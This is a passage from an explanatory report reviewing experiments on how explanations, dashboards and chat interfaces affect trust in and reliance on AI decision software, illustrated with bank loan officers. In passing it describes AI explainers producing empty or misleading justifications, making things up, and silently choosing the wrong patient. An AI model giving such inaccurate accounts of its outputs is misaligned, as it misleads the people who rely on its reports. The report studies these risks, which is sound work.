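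Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the models better, and they acknowledge that logical-sounding text might create only an illusion of understanding. Some results suggest that the text did improve understanding. Perceived understanding rose most for two of the hardest charts, and people who seldom used such tools gained more than those who used them often. But the larger gain among novices could also be an illusion, because they are the least likely to notice when an explanation lacks substance.

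Besides helping participants read the charts, the text included improvements in accuracy, which the researchers had instructed the language model to mention where relevant. For the circuit-board chart, it wrote that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. This evidence of better performance is a good reason to trust the system, but participants could be impressed by it without understanding the model. The circuit-board case cannot account for the whole gain in trust, which was still at least 0.23 points when any one of the seven cases was left out. To isolate the effect of explanation, a company would need to show both groups the same performance figures.

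### When people learn more than they wanted to

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied trust in a setting where the result mattered to users. In an online course, 103 students graded each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Students also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could tell who got a lower grade than expected. Each student saw one of three amounts of information and then rated their trust from 0 to 6.

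| Information shown | Average trust, grade about as expected | Average trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The final grade | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and a description of the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| The grade, the description, and the peers' original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Describing the adjustment closed the gap in trust between satisfied and disappointed students, but adding the original grades reopened it. Across all students, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust, so the overall average alone would not have shown this pattern.

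With the description, disappointed students' average trust was 0.70 points higher and satisfied students' was 0.48 points lower, so both differences helped close the gap. Kizilcec found no significant effect of information on the satisfied students' trust. The six groups were small, averaging about 17 students, so neither difference is certain.

Kizilcec suggests that the original grades confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. The grades may also have given some students a fair complaint, such as that the algorithm had reduced four high grades, in which case lower trust was reasonable. The description reassured students by presenting the adjustment as a correction for bias, but it gave them no way to check whether the algorithm had treated them fairly.

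A bank might see the same pattern. A loan officer who agrees with the software's recommendation has little reason to read the explanation, but she will read it closely if the software recommends rejecting one of her regular customers. Whether she trusts the software afterwards may depend on what she finds.

Revealing how a system works can also reduce its use by making it look too simple. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (2021), Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues asked 509 people to forecast demand for ten products from charts of past sales. Participants could revise their forecasts after seeing an algorithm's. Everyone saw the same algorithmic forecasts, but one group learned nothing about the algorithm, another learned that it averaged the last ten periods, and a third read how a neural network had calculated the forecasts. As in the algorithm appreciation experiments, weight on advice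 is how far participants moved from their own forecast towards the algorithm's.

| Description of the algorithm | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 7 | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecasts, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 | 49.3% | 111 |
| Average of the last ten periods | 6.36 | 36.5% | 135 |
| Neural network | 4.64 | 55.6% | 107 |

People who learned that the algorithm was a simple average understood it best but used it least. Using it less was a mistake because demand in the experiment varied randomly around a fixed level, and the average is the best forecast for such data. The algorithm alone was off by only 66 units. Learning about the average made people's final forecasts about 21 per cent less accurate than those of people who learned nothing about the algorithm.

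Haubitz and colleagues measured how much people used the advice, not how much they trusted it, so people may have trusted the simple average but thought they could improve on it. A better understanding of the system did not lead to greater use. The more participants considered the algorithm too simple for the task, the less they relied on it, but considering it too complex made no significant difference.

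Asking people whether they want transparency would not have revealed this problem. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, about 95 per cent of 450 students said they would want to know how an algorithm worked. The students then chose which spare parts to stock, with advice from a simple algorithm that gave the best possible answer. Those who read how the algorithm worked followed its advice less often than those who did not.

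Much business automation consists of simple rules, so the result matters for companies that plan to reveal them. A company could show the formula alongside how well the average forecasts demand, so that users do not have to judge its quality by its complexity. Haubitz and colleagues did not test this. Hiding the formula would be worse, because users could not recognise cases where it does not apply, such as a new product launch.

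### Feeling informed and noticing errors

An officer needs an explanation most when the software is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether transparency helps people notice errors, in four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. In the first, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw how much each feature, such as floor area, added to the price. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every version.

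People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. Guessing predictions is a better measure of understanding than a questionnaire, because participants had to use what they knew. But the people who saw its workings followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

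The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct these errors than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices closer to the American average and got much the same results.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they therefore showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between clear and opaque models essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw its workings corrected its errors better than in the first two experiments. The evidence that estimating prices first helps is weaker, because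 it comes from comparing separate experiments.

An attribution chart could distract a loan officer in the same way. Suppose a warehouse worker enters his annual salary of $40,000 in the box for monthly income. The chart would correctly show that income raised his score a great deal. The officer might check that the contributions add up but never question the income itself. A short warning that the income is twelve times what is usual for the job would be more useful, though it would explain nothing about the model.

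In their car-price experiment, Matschak and colleagues also examined participants' errors. They had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time, no better than chance. Over twelve decisions, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one an average of 0.995 times, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.600 times. Taking the advice therefore left them with about 0.4 fewer correct decisions on average.

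People who found the AI more transparent abandoned more right answers. In the researchers' model, this was the sum of opposing effects:

- Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the result, those who found it more transparent abandoned fewer right answers (−0.255).
- Perceived transparency went with more trust, and more trust went with abandoning more right answers (+0.211).
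- Perceived transparency also went with holding the AI responsible for the result, which again went with abandoning more right answers (+0.217).

Together these come to +0.173. The third effect is relevant to offices, where an employee remains responsible for a decision even if she feels that the software made it. But these figures concern people's impression of transparency, which the researchers did not assign. The charts themselves had no significant correlation with abandoning right answers (0.105) or correcting wrong ones (0.039). The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that explanations cause over-reliance, and no evidence that they prevent it.

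The effect of an explanation may also depend on the person reading it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications. Some participants saw how each feature had affected the particular decision, while others saw a rule or a summary of the model's general behaviour. Cau and Spano examined cases where the AI was wrong and showed low confidence, which gave careful readers some warning.

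Among people who said they did not much enjoy demanding thinking, 28 per cent copied the wrong answer when shown a rule or summary, and 11 per cent did so when shown the account of individual features. Among those who said they did enjoy it, the rates were 17 per cent with a rule or summary and 24 per cent with the account of features. This second group may have found reasons in the detail to accept a bad recommendation.

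This result should be replicated before anyone designs software around it. It comes from only 133 decisions, and the difference between the two kinds of people was barely significant (p = 0.041). The coefficients in the paper also imply much higher rates of copying for job applications, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages. Everyone in the analysis received an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. Still, a bank should not assume that its most thoughtful officers will resist a persuasive explanation.

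### Explanations without information

An empty explanation looks like a reason but gives the user no way to judge the output. An example is "The application scored 0.35 because the model assessed all the relevant factors." The reason would be just as true of an application that scored 0.90. A bank can detect many empty explanations by showing colleagues the text without the decision and asking them to guess what the software decided. If they do no better than chance, the text contains little information about the case.

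An explanation can pass this test and still be misleading, as the supplier-scoring agent's was. It can also be accurate but irrelevant to the user's decision.

Several of the experiments above do not rule out that empty explanations can raise trust. The students in Drozdal and colleagues' experiment became more willing to use models after seeing a diagram that contained no new evidence of the models' accuracy. People who read about the neural network moved closer to its advice, although they received the same advice as everyone else and rated their understanding of the network at only 4.64 out of 7. Participants in Truss and colleagues' experiment spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with the added text, a difference that was not statistically significant. The text may have helped them read the charts faster, or they may have skimmed it and found its presence reassuring.

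None of these experiments compared a real explanation with an empty one, so they cannot show how much of the gain in trust came from the information in the explanation. Adding a third group that sees an empty explanation of the same length would measure this. If trust averaged 3.4 with no explanation, 3.8 with an empty one and 3.9 with a real one, 0.4 of the 0.5-point gain would come from showing any text and 0.1 from its content. A company should not use empty explanations for live loan decisions, but it could run this comparison on past cases with known outcomes.

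Empty explanations are tempting for developers because they are easy to write and never reveal a fault. A language model can also produce them by accident, particularly if it is given a decision to justify but no record of how the software reached it. If the system is sometimes wrong, these explanations would raise trust in its wrong outputs as much as in its right ones.

### When greater trust is warranted

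Explanations seem most likely to raise trust when users cannot understand the output without help, when the explanation shows that a disappointing result came from a fair procedure, or when it helps users do their work. They are less likely to raise trust when users already agree with the result or when the explanation reveals a method that looks too crude for the job. These conditions are tentative because each rests on one or two experiments, and most participants were students or paid online volunteers with no stake in the process.

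Even a bad system can meet all of these conditions. Whether greater trust is warranted depends first on how often the system is right, which the bank has to measure separately. For example, users would have been wrong to trust the car-price AI more, however clear its charts were.

If the system is usually right, the bank should also compare officers' trust in its correct and incorrect recommendations. It can ask officers to rate their trust after each of a set of old applications with known outcomes. In this invented example, the software is right on 80 per cent of the applications, and the officers give the following ratings.

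| Average trust, 1 to 5 | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 3.48 | 4.04 |
| Correct recommendations | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Incorrect recommendations | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Difference between correct and incorrect | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Average trust has risen by more than half a point, but the officers have become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. A better explanation would widen the difference between their trust in good recommendations and in bad ones, even if average trust stayed the same. For example, it might mention a missing credit report or an implausible income, which would make the officer doubt that particular recommendation.

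Performance figures can also help, and Drozdal and colleagues' students ranked them first. But a single overall figure raises or lowers trust equally in every case, and a high overall figure did not improve decisions in Chae and colleagues' loan experiment. Figures for each type of application would give officers a reason to trust some recommendations more than others. If the software is right on 95 per cent of applications from salaried employees and 70 per cent of those from the self-employed, an officer who sees both figures knows to spend more time checking the self-employed applications.

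## Choosing between a conversation and a dashboard

Once a bank knows what its loan officers need to see, it can show it on a dashboard or let them ask for it in a chat. A dashboard can show an officer things she would not have thought to ask about, such as a late credit report, but she has to work out which chart answers her question. In a chat she only has to ask, but she may see only the answer.

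In the direct comparisons below, people who used a chat did not trust the system significantly more than people who used a dashboard, though some found the chat easier or more useful. The IBM group had expected conversation to make automation more transparent and therefore more trusted. In the largest comparison, the chats also took longer, and people who talked to a language-model agent gave up more of their own correct answers.

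### How a conversational explainer works

Suppose a loan officer types, "Why did this application score 0.35?" A typical conversational explainer answers in four steps:

1. A language model works out what she is asking and which application she means.
2. It chooses a tool, such as a function that calculates SHAP contributions, and fills in the details the tool needs, such as the case number.
3. Ordinary code runs the tool on the bank's scoring model and returns the numbers.
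4. The language model turns the numbers into a reply.

The language model that chats is separate from the statistical model that scored the application. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes such an explainer, whose language model picks from a fixed set of operations and does not generate the explanation's values. This reduces the risk of invented explanations, but errors can still occur at every step.

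| Step | Possible error | Would a fixed template for the result prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | The officer asks why the case is in her queue, and the reply explains the score | No |
| Choosing the tool and details | The reply describes a different applicant | No, but a heading with the applicant's name would make the error easier to notice |
| Running the tool | The tool gives a misleading result, as LIME did in Jan and colleagues' loan example | No |
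| Wording the result | The tool reports that debt lowered the score by 0.25, and the reply says the applicant will probably default | Yes |

The first error is likely if the bank has built tools that explain scores but none that reads the process log. The language model then has no correct tool to call, and an officer who wanted to know about the queue could easily accept a fluent answer about the debt ratio.

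*SimXAI* (2026), which adds a language model to existing explanation tools, usually preserved the information those tools returned. However, its developers warn that it can still make things up, and that a reply can accurately report a result that is incomplete or misleading. Comparing the reply with the tool's output would catch only the first problem.

### Keeping results away from the language model

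Developers can also leave out the fourth step. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes an assistant that explains a model's predictions of heart disease. Its language model produces only a list of functions to run and a short description of what it is about to do. The assistant's server runs the functions and puts the results into templates written by the developers. The language model never receives the results, even later in the conversation.

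It therefore cannot misreport a number. Patients' records also are not sent to the outside company that runs the language model, unless a user types something from them into a question. Users can see which functions the assistant ran, which helps them notice when it has misunderstood.

The drawback is that the language model never receives the results, so it cannot detect a mistake from a strange one. A correct answer therefore depends on the model choosing the right function with the right details. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 questions, some of which called for no function at all. The best, a version of Gemma 4, did exactly the right thing on 90 per cent of the questions, and the worst, Kimi K2.5, on 72 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the researchers later used with real users, scored 87 per cent.

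If every question had an independent 87 per cent chance of success, about half of all five-question conversations would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Real conversations should go better, because the test included many deliberately awkward questions and several of the models were small and cheap. But contradictory or ambiguous questions still call for care. When a question conflicted with what the user had said earlier, Gemini responded correctly in only 2 of 15 cases, compared with 13 for the best model. When users did not say which patient they meant, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes chose patient 0 or patient 1 without telling them.

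In a bank, that last mistake would give the officer an accurate explanation of the wrong customer's loan. Developers can prevent it with ordinary code that blocks a function from running unless the officer has selected an application.

Templates also make the conversation stilted. If the officer asks whether the debt ratio she has just seen is unusual, the language model can only run another function, not comment on the ratio. One person who tried the healthcare assistant noticed that it tended to return a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor. This stiffness seems acceptable when the figures affect a lending decision, but a bank could let the language model answer general questions, such as what a debt ratio is, in its own words.

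### Conversation and dashboard in loan decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* compared a conversational interface with a dashboard, using 306 people recruited online. Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers chose the applications so that the AI was right on seven of the ten. In an earlier trial without advice, people were right about 60 per cent of the time.

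Everyone saw the AI's advice, but the five groups had different ways to question it:

- One group had no explanations.
- The dashboard group could switch between five kinds of explanation, including SHAP contributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing an applicant's details to see what the AI would then predict.
- The scripted-chat group got the same explanations by choosing questions from buttons and menus.
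- The steered-chat group used a similar script, which also prompted them to check the three features behind their own first decision.
- The agent group could type any question, and an agent built on GPT-4 chose the explanations and put them into words.

| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
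| Agreement fraction | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| RAIR (switching to the AI when it was right) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR (keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every group with explanations had a significantly lower RSR than the group without them. The agent group's RSR was also significantly lower than the dashboard group's. The AI was wrong on only three applications, so each person's RSR depends on at most three decisions, but the differences between group averages are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

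The AI was more accurate than most participants, so following it more often made some sense. Someone who copied all its answers would have got 70 per cent right, which is higher than any group's average. But explanations should help people recognise when the AI is wrong, and these explanations did not. People agreed with the AI more often, yet accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). The agent group spent almost three times as long as the group without explanations and was only one percentage point more accurate.

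Conversation also did not raise trust significantly above the dashboard's level. Of He and colleagues' three trust scales, only the one for understanding and predictability differed significantly between interfaces. On that scale, the dashboard and both scripted chats scored higher than no explanation, but the chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports higher trust with conversation. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites the study, along with two others, as evidence that conversation improves understanding and trust compared with static displays. A manager who reads only such summaries will get too favourable an impression of conversation.

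The agent group's trust scores were slightly lower than the dashboard group's on all three scales, though not significantly. Yet the agent group abandoned more correct answers than any other group.

### Whether a stronger model would change the result

GPT-4 is far behind the language models of late 2026, so the agent's poor results may be out of date. The evidence for the agent is also weaker than for the other groups. He et al. registered their hypotheses and planned comparisons before collecting data, but added the agent afterwards as a follow-up. They recruited its 61 users for that follow-up, so those users may have differed from the other groups in ways that random assignment would normally even out.

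A better language model should choose explanations more sensibly and describe them more accurately. This might help with one of the agent's weaknesses. When participants named the three features that mattered most to their decisions, the agent group's choices matched the AI's ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups given explanations. The *SimXAI* user study is also somewhat encouraging, because people performed better and rated the interaction more highly when a language model replaced the conversational part of an older explainer. But the study compared two chat interfaces, so it does not show that either was better than a dashboard.

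Better wording would probably not solve the main problem. RSR fell from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard, even though it had no language model that could garble the explanations. When an AI wrongly rejects an applicant, an accurate explanation lists the features that led to the rejection. Those features can sound like good reasons, and a more articulate model could make them sound even better.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. In their data, people who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding tended to have a lower RSR (a correlation of −0.29). But RSR also tended to be lower among people whose chosen features matched the AI's ranking more closely (−0.30), and these people made more accurate decisions overall. An illusion cannot easily explain why people who understood the AI's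 ranking better also gave up right answers more often. Perhaps they had adopted that ranking themselves, which would help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

Tiredness might also explain the over-reliance. Participants received £4 for a session that the researchers expected to take 30 minutes, plus five pence for each correct decision. The agent group took 62 minutes on average. By the eighth application, a participant might accept the AI's answer just to finish. If slow replies caused much of the delay, a faster model could reduce over-reliance even if its explanations were no better.

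The agent's users sent 1,946 messages, roughly three for each application. Some asked for its opinion, such as whether the applicant was creditworthy. If an agent answers by repeating the scoring model's prediction, users may mistake that for a second opinion. A stronger model could make its own assessment and might detect an annual salary entered as monthly income. That could be very useful, but its assessments would have their own error rate, which the bank would need to test separately from the quality of the agent's explanations.

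### Useful for speed, but not when confidence matters

Conversation did better in a factory simulation described in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people, 18 of them with a background in computer science, used a commercial factory dashboard and a chatbot built on GPT-4o, both with access to the same invented production data. They did two tasks with each interface, one that required looking up facts and one that required a decision, such as which cutting machine wasted the most money while idle.

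Twelve participants rated the chatbot more useful, two preferred the dashboard, and six rated them equally. The researchers also asked which interface people would choose in specific situations.

| Circumstance | Chatbot | Dashboard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed is important | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| They need a direct answer | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| They need analysis | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| The task is complex | 5 | 5 | 10 |
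| They need confidence | 0 | 18 | 2 |

On the confidence question, all 18 participants who chose one interface chose the dashboard. If participants had no preference, the chance of all 18 choosing the same interface would be about 1 in 131,000 (2 × 0.5¹⁸). The paper reports a p-value of 1.000 for this question only because it tested for a preference for the chatbot.

In interviews, participants said the dashboard let them inspect the figures behind an answer. Some who doubted the chatbot repeated their question to see whether the answer changed. This takes time, and it tests consistency more than accuracy, since a chatbot that misreads a column the same way each time will repeat its wrong answer.

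The chatbot clearly saved people time in only two of the four tasks, by 41 per cent in a lookup task and 46 per cent in a decision task. Times for the other two did not differ significantly, and accuracy was clearly better with the chatbot in only one task. Each comparison involved only ten people per interface, so Figliè and colleagues could easily have missed real differences. The researchers had built the chatbot, and one of them holds a senior position at Zerynth, which supplied the dashboard.

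Computer science students probably know more than most people about how chatbots go wrong. Loan officers might be less wary of them, though professional responsibility could make them more careful. The students also said what they would choose, whereas He and colleagues recorded what people did. A loan officer could prefer a dashboard for important decisions and still accept a chatbot's answer when she has thirty applications to get through.

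### Five healthcare users

Barbu and colleagues also compared the fixed-template assistant with a dashboard. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose questionnaires showed signs of improper AI help or of taking part dishonestly for the payment. The remaining five answered six questions with each interface. Five people are too few to estimate how well either interface works, but their mistakes are informative.

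Participants were asked which feature had contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. With the chat, four of the five answered correctly. With the dashboard, all five gave the feature that mattered most across patients in general. The dashboard showed the patient's ranking and the overall ranking side by side without making clear which was which, and two participants commented on the confusion. Clearer labels might have fixed this, so the problem lies more with that dashboard than with dashboards in general. Still, conversation has the advantage that a user can ask about one patient and get an answer about that patient directly.

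The chat caused a different confusion. When asked to describe the model that made the predictions, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that handled the conversation. The predictions came from a simple decision tree, which was right for 80 per cent of the patients in a test. Someone who confuses the two might judge the predictions by how well Gemini writes, and a bank officer could take an eloquent chat as evidence of a good credit model. Showing the name of the prediction model and how often it is right above each result would make this less likely.

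Participants typically rated the chat two points higher (out of five) than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding. Median ratings for trust and likely future use were the same for both interfaces. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces the same on every measure. This may mean that chat helps newcomers most, but one participant is too few to establish that.

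One interviewee thought a dashboard looked more suitable for professional work because it shows the user's expertise. If officers feel the same way, some may avoid using a chat interface in front of customers even if it gives good answers.

### Telling users how sure the chatbot is

A chatbot could warn users that its answers may be wrong. Schmitt, Wambsganss and Janson (2022), in *Designing for Conversational System Trustworthiness*, tested such a warning with 104 graduate students, who used a chatbot to answer questions about a real university course. The chatbot replied only when its confidence that it had understood the question reached a threshold, 70 per cent in one version and 90 per cent in the other. For about half the students, it also stated this figure and warned that its answers might be wrong.

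Students noticed the statements, but their trust hardly changed, averaging 4.27 out of 7 with the statements and 4.14 without (p = 0.66). Trust also did not differ significantly between students who read that the chatbot's confidence was 70 per cent and those who read 90 per cent. The study had enough students to detect only fairly large effects, so a small change in trust remains possible.

However, students who saw the statements scored 11.5 out of 14 on the course questions, compared with 10.4 for the others. Schmitt and colleagues found no significant evidence that trust explained this gain. Perhaps the repeated warnings made students read the answers more carefully or rephrase their questions, but the experiment did not test this.

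The chatbot quoted the same figure every time, so students could not use that figure to tell which answers to doubt. The chatbot was also much simpler than a modern language model, with prepared answers for 70 kinds of request.

### Does it help if the system seems human?

A chat can have a name, a face and a friendly manner, which a dashboard usually lacks. *To Trust or Not To Trust* (Gupta, Basu and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on online housing recommendations with 240 participants, in which a conversational interface produced significantly more trust and satisfaction than a conventional web page. This is the best evidence here for the IBM group's expectation. But the experiment didn't test a dashboard that explains a decision, and conversation may suit housing because users have many preferences to describe.

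Conversation could appeal to users partly because it seems human. Gefen and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Distrust in Trusting Digital Worker Chatbots*, studied human-likeness with 781 American adults in March 2023. Participants imagined that they had lost $60,000 on shares and needed help with their taxes. They watched a one-minute video of a human accountant or an avatar that introduced itself as a digital worker, and then rated it.

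Perceived human-likeness predicted people's intention to hire the accountant more than twice as strongly as trust did, but this doesn't establish that a company should make its software seem more human and worry less about trust. The two ratings overlap. The human-likeness scale covered whether the expert would be caring and seemed authentic, while the trust scale covered whether the expert would show care and concern. Both ratings were also only correlated with hiring intention, within one questionnaire. Only the choice of video was random, and that comparison showed that people trusted the avatar somewhat less than the human (5.18 against 5.58 out of 7) and were less inclined to hire it (4.22 against 4.77).

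Nobody actually hired an accountant, and choosing one from an advertisement is very different from using software every day. A lively avatar might help a vendor sell a system to a bank's managers, but it would not help a loan officer tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

An assistant that seems human can also make people less willing to follow its advice. In *Chatbots as decision aids* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023), 48 people answered questions about surviving in the wilderness with help from an assistant on a messaging platform. An experimenter sent everyone messages from the same script, but half the participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and half to a researcher called Hugo. When the assistant contradicted their answer, people changed it 64 per cent of the time if they thought it was a chatbot and 31 per cent if they thought it was Hugo. Even when the assistant objected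 without giving a hint, people who thought it was a chatbot changed their answer half the time, compared with 13 per cent for Hugo.

The assistant contradicted right and wrong answers alike, so deferring to it was no sign of good judgement. The label may not explain the whole difference, since Hugo also replied more slowly and made small typing errors. But Amiot and colleagues' result fits the earlier finding that people give more weight to advice they believe comes from an algorithm. Removing the face and name from a bank's assistant might therefore make officers defer to it more instead of making them more critical of it.

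### Combining the two

Barbu and colleagues' three interviewees all wanted chat and a dashboard in one tool. One suggested adding a chat panel to the dashboard, another wanted dashboard displays inside the chat, and the third saw a place for both. In the factory study, half the participants said they would use both interfaces for a complex task. One participant found the dashboard better for exploring before they knew what to ask, and the chatbot better once they had a specific question.

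This is a good argument for a combined tool, but nobody in these studies used one. People also tend to say yes when asked if they would like two things together, especially when they don't have to pay for the combination or learn to use it. A combined tool could give officers the convenience of chat and the dashboard figures they need to check its answers. It could also lead them to accept the chat's answer and treat the charts beside it as proof that someone has already checked it.

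For staff who review individual cases, the screen should probably start with the facts an officer needs whether or not she asks for them. In the example application, it would show that the credit report is late and the score is provisional. The officer can then use the chat mainly to find things. When she asks why the score is low, the chat opens the list of contributions to that applicant's score, with the figures in a fixed template and links to their sources. This lets her ask in her own words without giving the language model a chance to change the numbers.

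Other business users may need only a conversation or only a dashboard. An employee who books two business trips a year has little reason to learn a dashboard, and a chat that shows the dates and price before submitting the request is probably enough. A supervisor who watches hundreds of payments needs to see unusual ones without asking about each, so a dashboard suits her better.

Both interfaces also took extra time in He and colleagues' experiment. The dashboard group spent 12 minutes longer than the group without explanations, and the agent group spent 40 minutes longer, or 1.2 and 4 extra minutes per application. These figures include time spent on instructions and questionnaires, and practised officers would be faster. But at those rates, an officer who handles 30 applications a day would spend an extra 36 minutes with the dashboard or two hours with the agent. A bank could limit the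 extra time by offering the chat only for applications that the software sends to manual review.

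## Checking whether greater trust leads to use at work

The IBM group's argument holds only if business users who trust software more because of its interface also use it more and keep using it. Surveys suggest they would, because people who think well of a system also tend to say they intend to use it. Field studies of what staff do in their own jobs have less straightforward results. At one company, staff followed a model they could not interpret more often than one they could. At another, managers ordered staff to use a tool for three weeks, and many kept using it afterwards. Most of these studies measured behaviour but not trust, so they can show what changed use but seldom whether trust was the reason.

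### Predicting use from a questionnaire

The Technology Acceptance Model, which the researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, predicts whether people will use a technology from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that it will help them do their job better, and perceived ease of use is the belief that it will take little effort. Employees rate statements about both, and about whether they intend to use the technology. Researchers then estimate two equations:

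- Usefulness = a × ease of use + other influences
- Intention = b × usefulness + c × ease of use

Ease of use appears in both because software that takes less effort is also more useful. If a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 0.2 (invented figures), raising ease of use by one standard deviation raises intention by 0.35 standard deviations (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5). The model doesn't include trust unless a researcher adds it.

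Wewerka (2020), in *A User Acceptance Model for Robotic Process Automation*, extended the model to software robots. Four things mattered most for usefulness and ease of use:

- facilitating conditions, meaning the support and resources employees have;
- result demonstrability, or how easily they can see what the robot achieves;
- their enjoyment of innovation;
- social influence, meaning what the people around them think.

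Trust is not one of the four. Result demonstrability involves employees seeing more of the system, but they see its results rather than its reasoning.

Makowska (2025) applied the same model to companies' decisions to introduce RPA, and also found that social influence was linked to usefulness, and facilitating conditions to ease of use. Usefulness also depended on price and on how well the process suited a robot, and involving users was linked to greater ease of use. However, Zubler and colleagues found no significant link between other people's opinions and expected usefulness among people connected to nonprofits, so the influences may differ between workplaces.

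*Robot Transparency and Employees’ Acceptance* (Yao, Li and Wang, 2025) provides the most direct support for the IBM argument. In two studies, employees accepted robots more readily when the robots were more transparent. Cognition-based trust, which comes from judging that something is competent and reliable, explained part of the link. The role of affect-based trust, which comes from emotional attachment, was not significant. If this result carries over to office software, a bank should work on showing what the system can do before making the assistant friendly.

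But people who accept a robot may not keep using it for years. Such surveys also usually measure trust and intention in the same questionnaire. Suppose that general enthusiasm for technology correlates at 0.6 with both trust ratings and stated intentions, and that nothing else connects the two. Trust and intention will then correlate at 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), even though a bank that raised its officers' trust would not change their intentions.

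Mayr, Stahmann and colleagues (2023) developed another acceptance model in *Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) for Intelligent Process Automation*, this one for automation that includes machine learning. They note that few companies have adopted such automation despite its economic potential, and suggest that employees' behaviour could be the reason. Testing this explanation would require records of what employees did.

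### How much employees use AI

American surveys from 2026 give very different impressions of AI use at work, depending on what they count.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year, third quarter | 53% |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly, published in October | 28% |
| Employees who use AI at work daily, third quarter | 16% |
| Employed adults who used generative AI for their jobs, May | 45.2% |
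| Share of all working hours that involved generative AI, May | 6.3% |

The figures for daily and occasional use come from the polling company Gallup, as reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). The weekly figure comes from a study by Gallup and two other organisations, described in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026). The May figures come from a survey of people aged 18 to 64, reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

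The share using generative AI for work had risen from 40.7 per cent the previous November. But if users work average hours, they spent about 14 per cent of their working time using it (6.3 ÷ 45.2), or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user in all these surveys. None of them measures how many people let software run a process from start to finish, or whether users trust it.

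### Staff who overruled the model they could read

Allocators at Tapestry, the American company behind Coach and Kate Spade, decide how many of each product to send to each shop. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment there with two algorithms, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown describes both algorithms in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half the decisions, the recommendation was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which an allocator could understand. For the other half, it came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of data along with promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow.

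When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the model they could not interpret. They also performed better with it than with an interpretable model of similar quality. When they overruled the simple average, shops ran out of stock more often and revenue was lower.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They call one explanation overconfident troubleshooting. For example, the average might recommend sending 12 handbags to a shop where the allocator expected to send 20. She knows the formula, so she looks for a reason the number is low. She decides that sales will recover because it rained for two of the three weeks, and she sends 20. She doesn't know how the machine learning model reached its number, so she can't explain it away like this and is more likely to accept it.

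An allocator's reason for overruling the formula will sometimes be correct. A three-week average doesn't account for next week's holiday, and someone who understands the formula can correct for that. Allocators at Tapestry overruled the formula too often, but knowing how it works might help staff who also see how their past corrections turned out.

The other explanation is that allocators knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine learning model, and took this as a sign that it was sound. The two models differed in readability, in the data they used and in who had helped build them, so the experiment cannot show how much readability contributed to the difference. However, the result agrees with the laboratory experiment by Haubitz and colleagues, in which people used the same forecasts less after learning that they came from a simple average.

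### Showing managers their results

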